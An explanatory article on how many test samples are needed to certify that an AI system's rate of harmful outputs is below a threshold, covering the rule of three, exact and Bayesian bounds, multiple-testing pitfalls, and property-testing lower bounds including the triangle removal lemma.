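# How many test samples it takes to certify that an AI system's failure rate is below ε

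## What it means to certify that a failure rate is below ε

Developers typically test an AI system for harmful behaviour before release by giving it a set of prompts and scoring the responses, then publish the results in a safety report. A test that finds no failures can still miss rare ones. For example, a system that gives one harmful answer in a million will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand prompts. Certifying a failure rate is therefore a more limited claim than "the system is safe". It means claiming, with a stated level of confidence, that the system's failure rate is below some small number, ε (epsilon). This is difficult because the number of tests required grows as ε shrinks.

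### Trials, judges and confidence

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chat model gives one kind of harmful answer, usable instructions for building a bomb. A trial is one independent test of the system, here one prompt and the model's response. A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether the response is a failure. The failure rate is the probability that a trial ends in failure when the tester draws the prompt from a stated distribution and the model responds with its usual randomness. A clean result is a test run in which the judge finds no failures.

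Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the failure rate depends as much on the judge and on how the testers try to provoke a failure as on the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives each response a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If they had also counted 0.5 as harmful, the measured rate would have stayed the same or gone up, with no change in the model.

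What counts as one trial also needs to be defined carefully. Suppose a specialist spends an afternoon trying to talk the model into giving bomb instructions and sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial would require starting over with a different operator or random seed. Counting each message as a trial would inflate the sample a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics in their own favour.

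A failure rate also depends on the distribution of prompts. If a model refuses every request for bomb-making instructions in English but grants most of them in Welsh, an English-only test will find no failures, however large it is. More generally, finding no failures on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

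"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. It means that if the true failure rate were ε or higher, the run would come out clean at most 5% of the time. That 5% is the false-certification probability, the chance that a system which ought to fail the test passes it. For an ε of 1%, 299 clean trials are enough, because a model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts gets through 299 of them without a failure with probability 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. (The general rule is about 3/ε clean trials.)

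Certification at 95% confidence means that a model with a failure rate of ε or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, which is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a certified model is good. Suppose that ε is 1%, and that 900 of every 1,000 models tested fail on 1% of prompts while the other 100 never fail. About 45 of the bad models will pass, along with all 100 good ones, so almost a third of the certified models are bad even though the test passed only 5% of the bad ones. To work out the probability that a particular model is safe after a clean result, one also needs an estimate of how likely that was before the test.

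### Bounding, estimating and comparing

"The failure rate is below 1%" is a bound, "the failure rate is 1%, give or take 0.1 percentage points" is an estimate, and "the new model fails half as often as the old one" is a comparison. Safety reports and their readers mix up these three kinds of claim, although they require very different amounts of testing.

The bound takes 299 clean trials, as above, and a model with a 1% failure rate would average about three failures in that many. The comparison takes far more. Kaur calculates that a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models, or some 7,400 in all, because the tester has to tell two noisy counts apart. With that many prompts, the worse model produces about 37 failures on average and the better one about 18, and either count can easily be off by half a dozen.

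Estimating a failure rate can take even more samples than certifying that it is below ε. Estimating a rate near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 38,000 samples by the usual normal approximation. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so a margin ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many samples. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) gives the same relationship for election polls.

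So a test can be large enough to bound a model's failure rate but much too small to rank the model against its predecessor. Two models with true failure rates of zero and 0.9% can both complete 299 prompts without a failure, and the results then wouldn't show which is better.

### One prompt or all prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions once and answer the same request the next time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted answer. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs.

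Two models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one model answers each request for bomb-making instructions with probability 1 in 2,000, while another always refuses 999 out of every 1,000 such requests but answers the remaining request half the time. Both have a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. Someone who sends the first model the same request 2,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer. Most people who repeat a request to the second model will never get an answer, but someone who finds the right wording will need only about two attempts.

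Angell and colleagues measured how much the two views can differ. They gave 313 harmful queries to several small open models without trying to bypass the models' training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of its responses were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query at ordinary randomness, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. These results are compatible because the 74.0% is the share of queries that fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, not the chance that the next response will be harmful.

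Published reports do not always distinguish the failure rate per prompt from the failure rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

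### From a rate to a number of failures

Rates that look negligible in a test stop looking negligible at the scale on which people use these systems. The expected number of failures a day is the failure rate times the number of responses a day:

| Failure rate | Failures a day at 1 billion responses | Failures a day at 2.5 billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
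| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 1 | 2.5 |

The figure in the right-hand column is real but old. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, quotes OpenAI's consumer product lead as putting weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. If the average user writes as much as before, that makes more than 4 billion messages a day. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that evaluations, by contrast, might cover thousands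 of examples, and argues that testers can easily miss rare behaviour.

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the average number of failures. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day at a rate of 10⁻⁶ give one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, about 37% of days have none.

The failure rate and the volume must also refer to the same set of requests. If one message in 100,000 asks for bomb instructions, a chatbot that receives a billion messages a day gets 10,000 such requests, and a failure rate of 10⁻³ on those requests gives ten failures a day. Multiplying that rate by all billion messages would give a million failures, which is too high by a factor of 100,000. A test made up only of bomb requests therefore needs fewer samples than the table suggests, provided that we know how common such requests are and that the test requests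 resemble the real ones.

### How small ε has to be

The right value of ε depends on how bad the failure is. Suppose a developer's service gives a billion responses a day. If the developer can tolerate a thousand rude answers a day, ε for rudeness is 10⁻⁶. If the developer can tolerate one usable set of weapon instructions in ten years, during which the service gives about 3.65 trillion responses, ε for that failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

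That calculation treats the answer itself as the harm. Most people who receive dangerous instructions could not or would not use them. If only one recipient in a thousand used them to carry out an attack, a limit of one attack in ten years would allow an ε a thousand times larger, but nobody can measure that fraction in a test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly notes that the likelihood of potentially harmful events is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harms that may follow.

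Older industries have long set limits in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes methods for showing that more severe failures of an aircraft system are less probable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. For one class of new vertical take-off aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness gives an allowable rate of 10⁻³ for minor failures. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. None of these numbers carries over to a chat model, whose failures are naturally counted per response rather than per flight-hour or plant-year.

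AI developers have mostly not stated comparable limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level was, and the reviewers wanted it to state a maximum, ideally in terms of probability and severity. Without a stated maximum, an evaluator can still certify that a failure rate is below 1% but cannot say whether 1% is low enough.

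Severity should also affect the confidence level. Kaur derives the strength of evidence to demand from the harm each wrong decision would cause. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should require evidence that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Raising the confidence level adds fairly few trials compared with lowering ε. In the simple test for an ε of 1%, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 459, while cutting ε to 0.1% at 95% confidence raises it to nearly 3,000.

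### Two ways for the number of tests to grow

Plain sampling, which means drawing trials from the target distribution and counting failures, requires a number of failure-free trials proportional to 1/ε, so an ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The same scaling appears in property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science. A property tester is a randomized algorithm that reads a small part of a very large object, such as a network, and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. Gishboliner and Shapira compare it to election polling, where the sample size depends on the desired accuracy and not on the size of the electorate. Here ε measures distance from a property instead of a failure rate, and an object is ε-far from a property if at least an ε-fraction of it would have to change for it to have the property. *A basic lower bound for property testing*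 (Fischer, 2024) proves that for every non-trivial property, the number of queries (entries of the object read) must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

For some properties the known guarantees are far worse. The standard example is triangle-freeness: a network is triangle-free if it contains no three points that are all directly linked to one another. The best general upper bound on the number of queries needed to test this grows like a tower function, a stack of twos in which each is the exponent of the one below. The sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term has 19,729 digits. The height of the stack in this bound grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving ε makes the tower taller. *Minimum-degree thresholds beyond bounded colourability* (2026) reports that this was still the best general bound in October 2026. Nobody has shown that testing requires that many queries. The proven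 minimum grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but is far smaller than the tower bound, and Gishboliner and Shapira call it a major open problem to find a bound that is not of tower type or to show that none exists.

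## Proofs about independent trials: why a bound of ε takes about 3/ε clean samples

The simplest test of a failure rate is to run a fixed number of independent trials and pass the system only if none of them ends in failure. A system that fails with probability ε on each trial gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − ε, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − ε)^n. Systems with higher failure rates are less likely to get through. To keep the false-certification probability at or below some level α, the tester therefore has to choose n so that

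(1 − ε)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε. At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so n comes to about 3/ε. The exact numbers are:

| ε | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
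| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The number of trials depends on the false-certification probability α only through its logarithm, so cutting α from 5% to one in a million requires only 4.6 times as many trials. Cutting ε by the same factor of 50,000 requires 50,000 times as many.

Passing far fewer than 3/ε trials without a failure is weak evidence that the failure rate is below ε. A system with a failure rate of ε passes 1/ε trials without a failure 37% of the time. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would get through 10,000 prompts without a failure 90.5% of the time. The formula assumes independent trials, so a clean run on families of near-identical prompts is weaker evidence than a clean run on the same number of independent prompts.

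### The rule of three and the exact bound

Solving the formula for ε instead of n gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. T. A. Louis published a note on the problem in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality.

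Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Eypasch concluded that recommending keyhole surgery as the method of choice based on a single series was premature or even irresponsible.

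The rule of three approximates an exact bound that Clopper and Pearson worked out half a century earlier in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). For k failures in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time. With no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 clean trials this gives 0.574%, against 0.577% from the rule of three, and even for 20 trials it gives 14%, against 15%. If the run of 520 contains one failure, the bound rises to about 0.91%. Many statistical packages report a two-sided interval by default, with half of the 5% allotted to the lower end, so the upper limit after a clean run is about 3.7/n.

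The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks is useless when a test has no failures, because it estimates the margin of error from the observed failure rate and so gives a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns clinical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when they have seen no adverse events. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, and according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require them for that reason. They are usually somewhat wider than necessary because the number of failures has to be a whole number.

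A system whose failure rate is exactly 3/n averages three failures in n trials, and it has more than three about 35% of the time. The rule of three therefore doesn't imply that n clean trials will be followed by at most three failures in the next n. People sometimes use the rule to make this forecast, an extension that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) call incorrect in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*.

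### Why no test does better

A cleverer analysis of the same trials cannot reduce the number needed. Compare a perfect system, which never fails, with a flawed one that fails with probability ε on each trial. The perfect system always produces a clean record. The flawed system produces the same record with probability (1 − ε)^n, and when it does, nothing in the record tells the two apart. If a test passes the perfect system with probability 1 − β, it must therefore pass the flawed one with probability at least (1 − β)(1 − ε)^n. Keeping that below α requires

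n ≥ ln((1 − β)/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

When β is zero, so that the test always passes a perfect system, this is exactly the zero-failure formula. Letting the test sometimes reject perfect systems saves very few trials. For an ε of 1% at 95% confidence, rejecting 5% of perfect systems lowers the number of trials from 299 to 293. Rejecting half of them lowers it only to 230. The tester would do this by running 230 trials and, if none failed, tossing a coin to decide whether the system passes.

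The proof assumes that the tester sees only whether each trial failed, or at least that clean responses from the two systems look alike. It does not cover methods that read a model's internal probabilities or steer it towards failures, because these use extra information.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, compare the same two failure rates, zero and ε, to show that the number of samples needed also depends on how common each kind of system is. Suppose one system in 1,000 fails on 1% of trials, the rest never fail, and a regulator wants the overall chance of a wrong verdict to be at most one in 10,000. The test then only has to catch nine out of ten flawed systems, which takes 230 clean trials. If instead one system in 1,000 never fails and the rest are flawed, the test has to catch nearly all of the flawed ones to meet the same standard,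 which takes 917 clean trials.

### The same floor in property testing

In property testing, ε is the fraction of an object that would have to change for it to have the property, but the 1/ε lower bound on samples arises for the same reason. The simplest case is testing whether a long string of bits contains only zeros. A string that is ε-far from this property has ones in at least an ε-fraction of its positions, and the tester does not know where they are.

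Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, a university lecture course, proves that fewer than 1/(3ε) queries are not enough. For an ε of 1%, imagine cutting the string into 100 equal blocks. An adversary tosses a coin and either leaves the whole string at zero or fills one randomly chosen block with ones. A tester with 33 queries can look into at most 33 blocks. It has to accept the string if it sees only zeros, because otherwise it would be wrong whenever the string really is all zeros, which is half the time. But then it also accepts whenever the ones lie in one of the 67 blocks that it did not look into. It is therefore wrong at least 33.5% of the time, and the usual standard in property testing allows an error of at most one third. (That standard is much looser than 95% confidence, which is why the constant is 1/3 here and 3 in the zero-failure test.)

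Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help the tester in this problem. Every answer is zero until the tester finds a one, and then it is done. The tester could therefore list in advance the positions it would read if every answer were zero, and following that list would work just as well.

Fischer's proof covers all non-trivial properties by turning each into a version of this problem. Let U be an object that is far from having the property, and let V be the object nearest to U that has it. Copying U's values into V at m of the places where they differ produces an object exactly m changes away from having the property. (If fewer changes were enough, some object with the property would be closer to U than V is, but V is the nearest.) V corresponds to the all-zero string, and the m altered places correspond to the ones.

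If the tester makes q queries, an adversary can alter the m places in D that the tester is least likely to read. The chance that the tester reads any of them is at most qm/|D|, where |D| is the number of places in D. A tester that meets the usual standard must behave differently on the original and altered objects at least a third of the time, so it needs at least |D|/(3m) queries. When D is a fixed fraction of the whole object and m is an ε-fraction, this lower bound is proportional to 1/ε.

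Adaptive queries reduce the number of queries needed to test some properties, but never below this lower bound. *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (2025) studies patterns in strings of letters. For some patterns, testers that fix their queries in advance and never reject a valid string need a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε)/ε, while an adaptive tester can use a number proportional to 1/ε.

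Unlike the reader of an all-zero string, someone trying to break a chat model may get a hint from a hesitant refusal about which request to try next. Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive attacks can beat the 1/ε scaling for rare harms.

### What stricter questions cost

The zero-failure test is hard on good systems. A model with a failure rate of ε/3 comfortably meets the limit, but it averages one failure in 3/ε trials and so fails the test about 63% of the time. Even a model at ε/30 fails almost 10% of the time. A tester can reduce these errors by allowing a few failures in a longer run:

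| Failures allowed | Trials needed at 95% confidence | Trials for ε = 1% | Chance that a model at ε/3 fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/ε | 299 | 63% |
| 1 | 4.7/ε | 473 | 47% |
| 2 | 6.3/ε | 628 | 35% |
| 3 | 7.8/ε | 773 | 26% |

All four tests are equally unlikely to pass a model whose failure rate is ε. The extra trials in the longer tests only make a good model less likely to fail by chance. To pass a model with a rate of ε/3 nine times out of ten, a test has to allow seven failures in about 13/ε trials. A developer who expects the true rate to be hundreds of times below ε can use the zero-failure test with little risk of failing, but one who expects it to be only a few times below ε should plan for a longer test.

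Estimating a failure rate p to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384/p trials, enough to expect 384 failures. The precision depends on the number of failures observed. A count of 384 has a standard deviation of about 20, so its 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10% of the count. For a rate of one in a million, the estimate takes 384 million trials, while certifying that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million.

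Telling a failure rate of p from a rate of p/2 takes about 19/p trials, if the tester wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p and an 80% chance of passing a model whose rate is p/2. Comparing two models whose rates are both unknown takes more trials. Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per model at a rate of 1% is about 37/p.

All of these numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε or 1/p. The growth is faster when both rates being compared are well away from 0% and 100%, as in an election poll. Distinguishing 50% from 51%, with the same 95% confidence and 80% chance of success, takes about 15,500 trials, while 299 are enough to distinguish 0% from 1%. Over n trials, a one-point gap changes the expected count by 0.01n, but when the rates are near 50%, chance alone moves the count by about half the square root of n. The gap stands out from this random variation only when n is large compared with 1/ε²,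 where ε is now the distance between the two rates. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) gives the number of flips needed to tell a fair coin from one with bias ε as proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed chance of error.

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, prove that no general method of estimating an average to within ε can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers methods in which each sample can depend on the earlier ones, and methods with no fixed number of samples. To handle the latter, they cut off any run that goes on much longer than average. Few runs do, so the shortened method is almost as accurate as the original, and the bound for fixed-length methods applies to it.

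If the judge makes mistakes, a test for rare failures can become a problem of estimating a rate, as in polling. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Even a perfect model will then get flagged, so the tester has to distinguish a flag rate of 1% from one of about 1.1%. That takes about 65,000 trials (again with an 80% chance of passing a perfect model) instead of 2,995. Having a careful person review every flagged response removes most of the problem, because the tester can then count real failures again.

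The required sample sizes differ so much because they depend on how little the two distributions overlap, which the Hellinger divergence measures. Pensia and colleagues report that when the two distributions are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed to tell them apart is proportional to log(1/δ) divided by this divergence. The divergence is 1 minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the square root of the product of the outcome's two probabilities. It is about ε/2 for rates of 0 and ε, 0.043p for p and p/2, and ε²/2 for 50% and 50% + ε. Pensia and colleagues' formula gives the number of samples only up to a constant factor, and *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) notes that other factors also matter for tests that are only slightly better than guessing.

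### Stopping early, testing many categories and trying again

A tester can stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, so a model that fails on 10% of prompts will use about 10 prompts on average instead of 299. A perfect model still has to complete the full run. Stopping clean runs at a random point doesn't reduce their required average length below about 3/ε trials, because (1 − ε)^n is convex in n, so the short runs add more false certificates than the long ones prevent.

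Extending a test after a failure raises the probability of false certification. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials for an ε of 1%, sees one failure, and continues to 473 trials because the table above allows one failure in 473. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has two opportunities to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester would also go on to 628 trials and accept two failures, the probability rises to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, such a model would eventually pass. The tester can keep the total at or below 5% by fixing the stages in advance and dividing the 5% among them. Giving half to the first stage, for example, lengthens it from 299 clean trials to 368.

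Testing many categories of harm raises a similar problem if each category gets its own certificate. If a model's failure rate is exactly ε in all of 20 categories and each category gets 3/ε trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the chance of any false certificate below α across k categories, the tester can allow each category only an α/k chance of a false certificate, which takes about ln(k/α)/ε trials per category. At 95% confidence, that is about 6.0/ε trials per category for 20 categories and 9.9/ε for 1,000.

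A developer who releases the model only if every category is clean does not need this correction. If any one category has a failure rate of ε, the model's chance of passing is at most 5%, whatever happens in the others. However, this rule can reject good models. A model with a failure rate of ε/30 in each of 20 categories averages two failures over the whole test and is rejected 86% of the time.

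Adding up separate bounds gives an overly cautious total. After 300 clean trials in each of 20 categories, the rule of three bounds each failure rate at 1%, and these bounds add up to 20%. But if the actual rates added up to 20%, a clean record across all the categories would be almost impossible. The combined record shows with 95% confidence that the rates add up to no more than about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism, so the result is more cautious than the stated 5% implies.

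Repeated attempts are harder to police because they may look like ordinary development. Suppose a developer tests a model, sees it fail, trains a new version and tests again. If the retraining makes no difference and every version has a failure rate of exactly ε, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the first fourteen passes is over 50%. An auditor who sees only the last test will see a clean run of the required length.

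One solution is to halve the allowed probability of false certification with each version, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth version would then need about 9.9/ε clean trials. Each version also needs fresh prompts. If the developer has trained the model on the prompts it failed last time, its answers to them are weak evidence of its failure rate on new ones.

### The Bayesian reading

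A Bayesian analysis gives the probability, after a clean run of n samples, that a particular system is bad. It starts from a prior, the probability assigned to each failure rate before the test. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with that rate would produce a clean run, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the prior treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1). This is almost the same as the rule of three, but another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that statisticians use both priors to represent a lack of information, and that the two give conflicting results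 when there are no failures. Both priors also assign a 50% probability to failure rates above 50%, which almost nobody would believe of a product close to release.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, doctors give a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure gives a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%.

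The choice of prior makes just as much difference for an AI model. The table adds two other evaluators to the earlier example, in which 90% of models were bad. All three see the same 299 clean trials:

| Belief before the test | Chance before the test that the rate is 1% or more | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of models fail on 1% of prompts and the rest never fail | 90% | 31% |
| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 99% | 4.9% |
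| The rate lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹, with each power of ten equally likely | 20% | 0.2% |

The evaluator in the bottom row learns a lot about whether the failure rate exceeds 1% but much less about whether it exceeds lower thresholds. Their probability that the rate is above 10⁻⁴ falls only from 60% to 39%.

After this test, a developer who uses the confidence reading can say that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would have passed at most 5% of the time. This claim needs no prior, but it holds only if the developer followed the testing plan and discloses any earlier attempts. A Bayesian can give a probability that the model's failure rate is below 1%, but must state and defend a prior. That probability does not depend on when the tester planned to stop, but it does depend on the prior, and a developer with a favourable prior can reach a reassuring conclusion from very few trials.

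Neither reading justifies using the upper bound as a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A Bayesian estimate that also used what experts knew about the test gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" figure had made the danger look about a third as large as it was. The same mistake is possible with AI models. If an old model had 299 clean trials and a new one had 2,995, their upper bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but the tenfold difference comes only from the sizes of the two tests.

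## Proofs about triangle-freeness: how a query count becomes a tower of exponents

A tester who reads one random position of a string that is ε-far from all zeros has at least an ε chance of finding a fault. But a network that is ε-far from triangle-free can need many changes and still contain so few triangles that a tester who looks at three random points will almost never find one. The tower of exponents comes from attempts to prove that triangles can't be too rare.

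### Graphs, distance and testers

A graph is a network of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. In the dense-graph model, the tester can check whether any two of a graph's n vertices share an edge, and each check is one query. Gishboliner and Shapira define a graph as ε-far from a property if adding and removing up to εn² edges cannot give it the property. For triangle-freeness, only removals help. Any graph can be made triangle-free by splitting its vertices into two well-chosen groups and removing the edges inside each group. This removes at most half the edges, which is at most about n²/4, so no graph is ε-far from triangle-free for an ε above 1/4.

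The model suits only graphs in which a sizeable fraction of all pairs share an edge. A social network of a billion people with 500 friends each has 250 billion edges, which is less than a millionth of n². For any ε above that fraction, the network counts as close to triangle-free, however many triangles of mutual friends it contains, because removing all its edges is within the allowance.

A tester is usually required to err with probability at most 1/3 on graphs that have the property and on ε-far graphs. Either answer is acceptable for graphs in between. A one-sided tester never rejects a graph that has the property, while a two-sided tester may err in both directions. Running a one-sided tester three times, and rejecting if any run rejects, cuts the maximum chance of passing an ε-far graph from 1/3 to 1/27.

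The triangle tester draws s vertices at random, checks all s(s − 1)/2 pairs among them for edges and rejects if it finds a triangle. It is one-sided, meaning that it never rejects a triangle-free graph, because a sample from such a graph contains no triangles. Any one-sided tester must find a triangle before rejecting, because if the edges it has seen form no triangle, the graph may have no other edges and so be triangle-free.

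Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help much either. Gishboliner and Shapira cite a theorem of Goldreich and Trevisan that converts any tester making q queries into one that samples a number of vertices proportional to q and queries every pair among them. The conversion at most squares the number of queries, up to a constant factor, which can be a large increase in practice but cannot turn a polynomial into a tower.

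The number of vertices needed depends on δ, the share of vertex triples that are triangles. Drawing triples one at a time is the zero-failure test with δ in place of ε, and about 1.1/δ triples give a two-thirds chance of finding a triangle. A sample of s vertices contains about s³/6 triples, so it may give the same chance with far fewer vertices. But s must be at least roughly the cube root of 1/δ, because a smaller sample contains too few triangles on average to give that chance.

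The tester has to work on every graph, so the number of queries it needs depends on δ(ε), the smallest fraction of vertex triples that can be triangles in a large graph that is ε-far from triangle-free. In most graphs, triangles are common. If a coin toss decides each edge, about one triple in eight is a triangle, and nine random triples are enough to find one with probability above 2/3.

### The removal lemma

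A simple count gives a first bound on δ(ε). In a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free, we can pick triangles one by one, never using an edge twice, until no more are available. Removing every edge of the chosen triangles would leave the graph triangle-free, so we must have chosen at least εn²/3 triangles. But the graph has about n³/6 triples of vertices, so the share guaranteed to be triangles is only 2ε/n, which shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. A tester relying on this count would need larger samples for larger graphs.

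Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s that the share does not shrink to zero. By their triangle removal lemma, for every ε there is a positive δ, the same for graphs of every size, such that if fewer than a δ-fraction of a graph's triples are triangles, removing fewer than εn² edges can make it triangle-free. Equivalently, in a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free, at least a δ-fraction of the triples are triangles, so the tester's sample need not grow with n.

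The proof uses Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which divides the vertices of any graph into a limited number of equal groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups look random. The density of a pair of groups is the fraction of possible edges between them that the graph contains. A pair is γ-regular if its density changes by at most γ when each group is replaced by any subset containing at least a γ-fraction of its vertices. The lemma states that for every γ there is a number T such that every graph can be divided into at most T equal groups with at most γt² pairs that are not γ-regular, where t is the number of groups.

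To prove the removal lemma for a given ε, we set γ = ε/3 and divide the graph in this way into at least 1/γ groups. We then remove three kinds of edges. There are at most γn²/2 edges inside groups, because the groups are small. There are at most γn² edges between the groups of irregular pairs, because there are at most γt² such pairs with at most (n/t)² edges each. There are also at most γn² edges between the groups of pairs whose density is below 2γ. The total is at most 2.5γn², which is less than εn², so if the graph was ε-far from triangle-free, at least one triangle is left.

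The three corners of this triangle lie in three different groups, A, B and C, and each two of these form a regular pair with density at least 2γ. It follows that there are many more triangles:

1. Consider the vertices in A that have edges to less than a γ-fraction of B. If they made up a γ-fraction of A or more, they would be a part of A whose density to B was more than γ below that of the whole pair, which regularity rules out. So they make up less than a γ-fraction of A, and the same argument works for C.
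2. At least a (1 − 2γ)-fraction of the vertices in A therefore have edges to a γ-fraction or more of both B and C.
3. For each such vertex, regularity between B and C makes the density between its neighbours in B and its neighbours in C at least γ. Every edge between those neighbours completes a triangle.

Each group has n/t vertices, so there are at least (1 − 2γ)γ³(n/t)³ triangles. If ε is 0.1, then γ is 1/30 and the share of triples that are triangles is at least about 0.0002/t³. With 30 groups, that would be one triple in 130 million. That guarantee is weak but still polynomial in ε. The tower comes from the number of groups, t, which may have to be far larger than 30.

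### How the tower arises

The proof of the regularity lemma starts with an arbitrary division into groups and repeatedly refines it. It measures progress with a score between 0 and 1, the average of the squared densities over all pairs of groups. If too many pairs are irregular, each of them contains parts whose density is unusually high or low, and the proof cuts both groups along the boundaries of those parts. Separating areas of uneven density raises the score. For example, a pair with density 1/2 contributes 1/4, but if it separates into two equal halves with densities 0 and 1, they contribute 1/2 on average. In the textbook version, each round raises the score by about γ⁵, so there can be at most about 1/γ⁵ rounds. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 1/30, the limit is about 24 million rounds.

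The number of groups grows exponentially in every round. With t groups, each one can belong to t − 1 irregular pairs, and each pair may cut it in two, leaving up to 2^(t−1) pieces. Four groups can become 32 after one round and about 69 billion after two. After three rounds, the number of groups may have over 20 billion digits.

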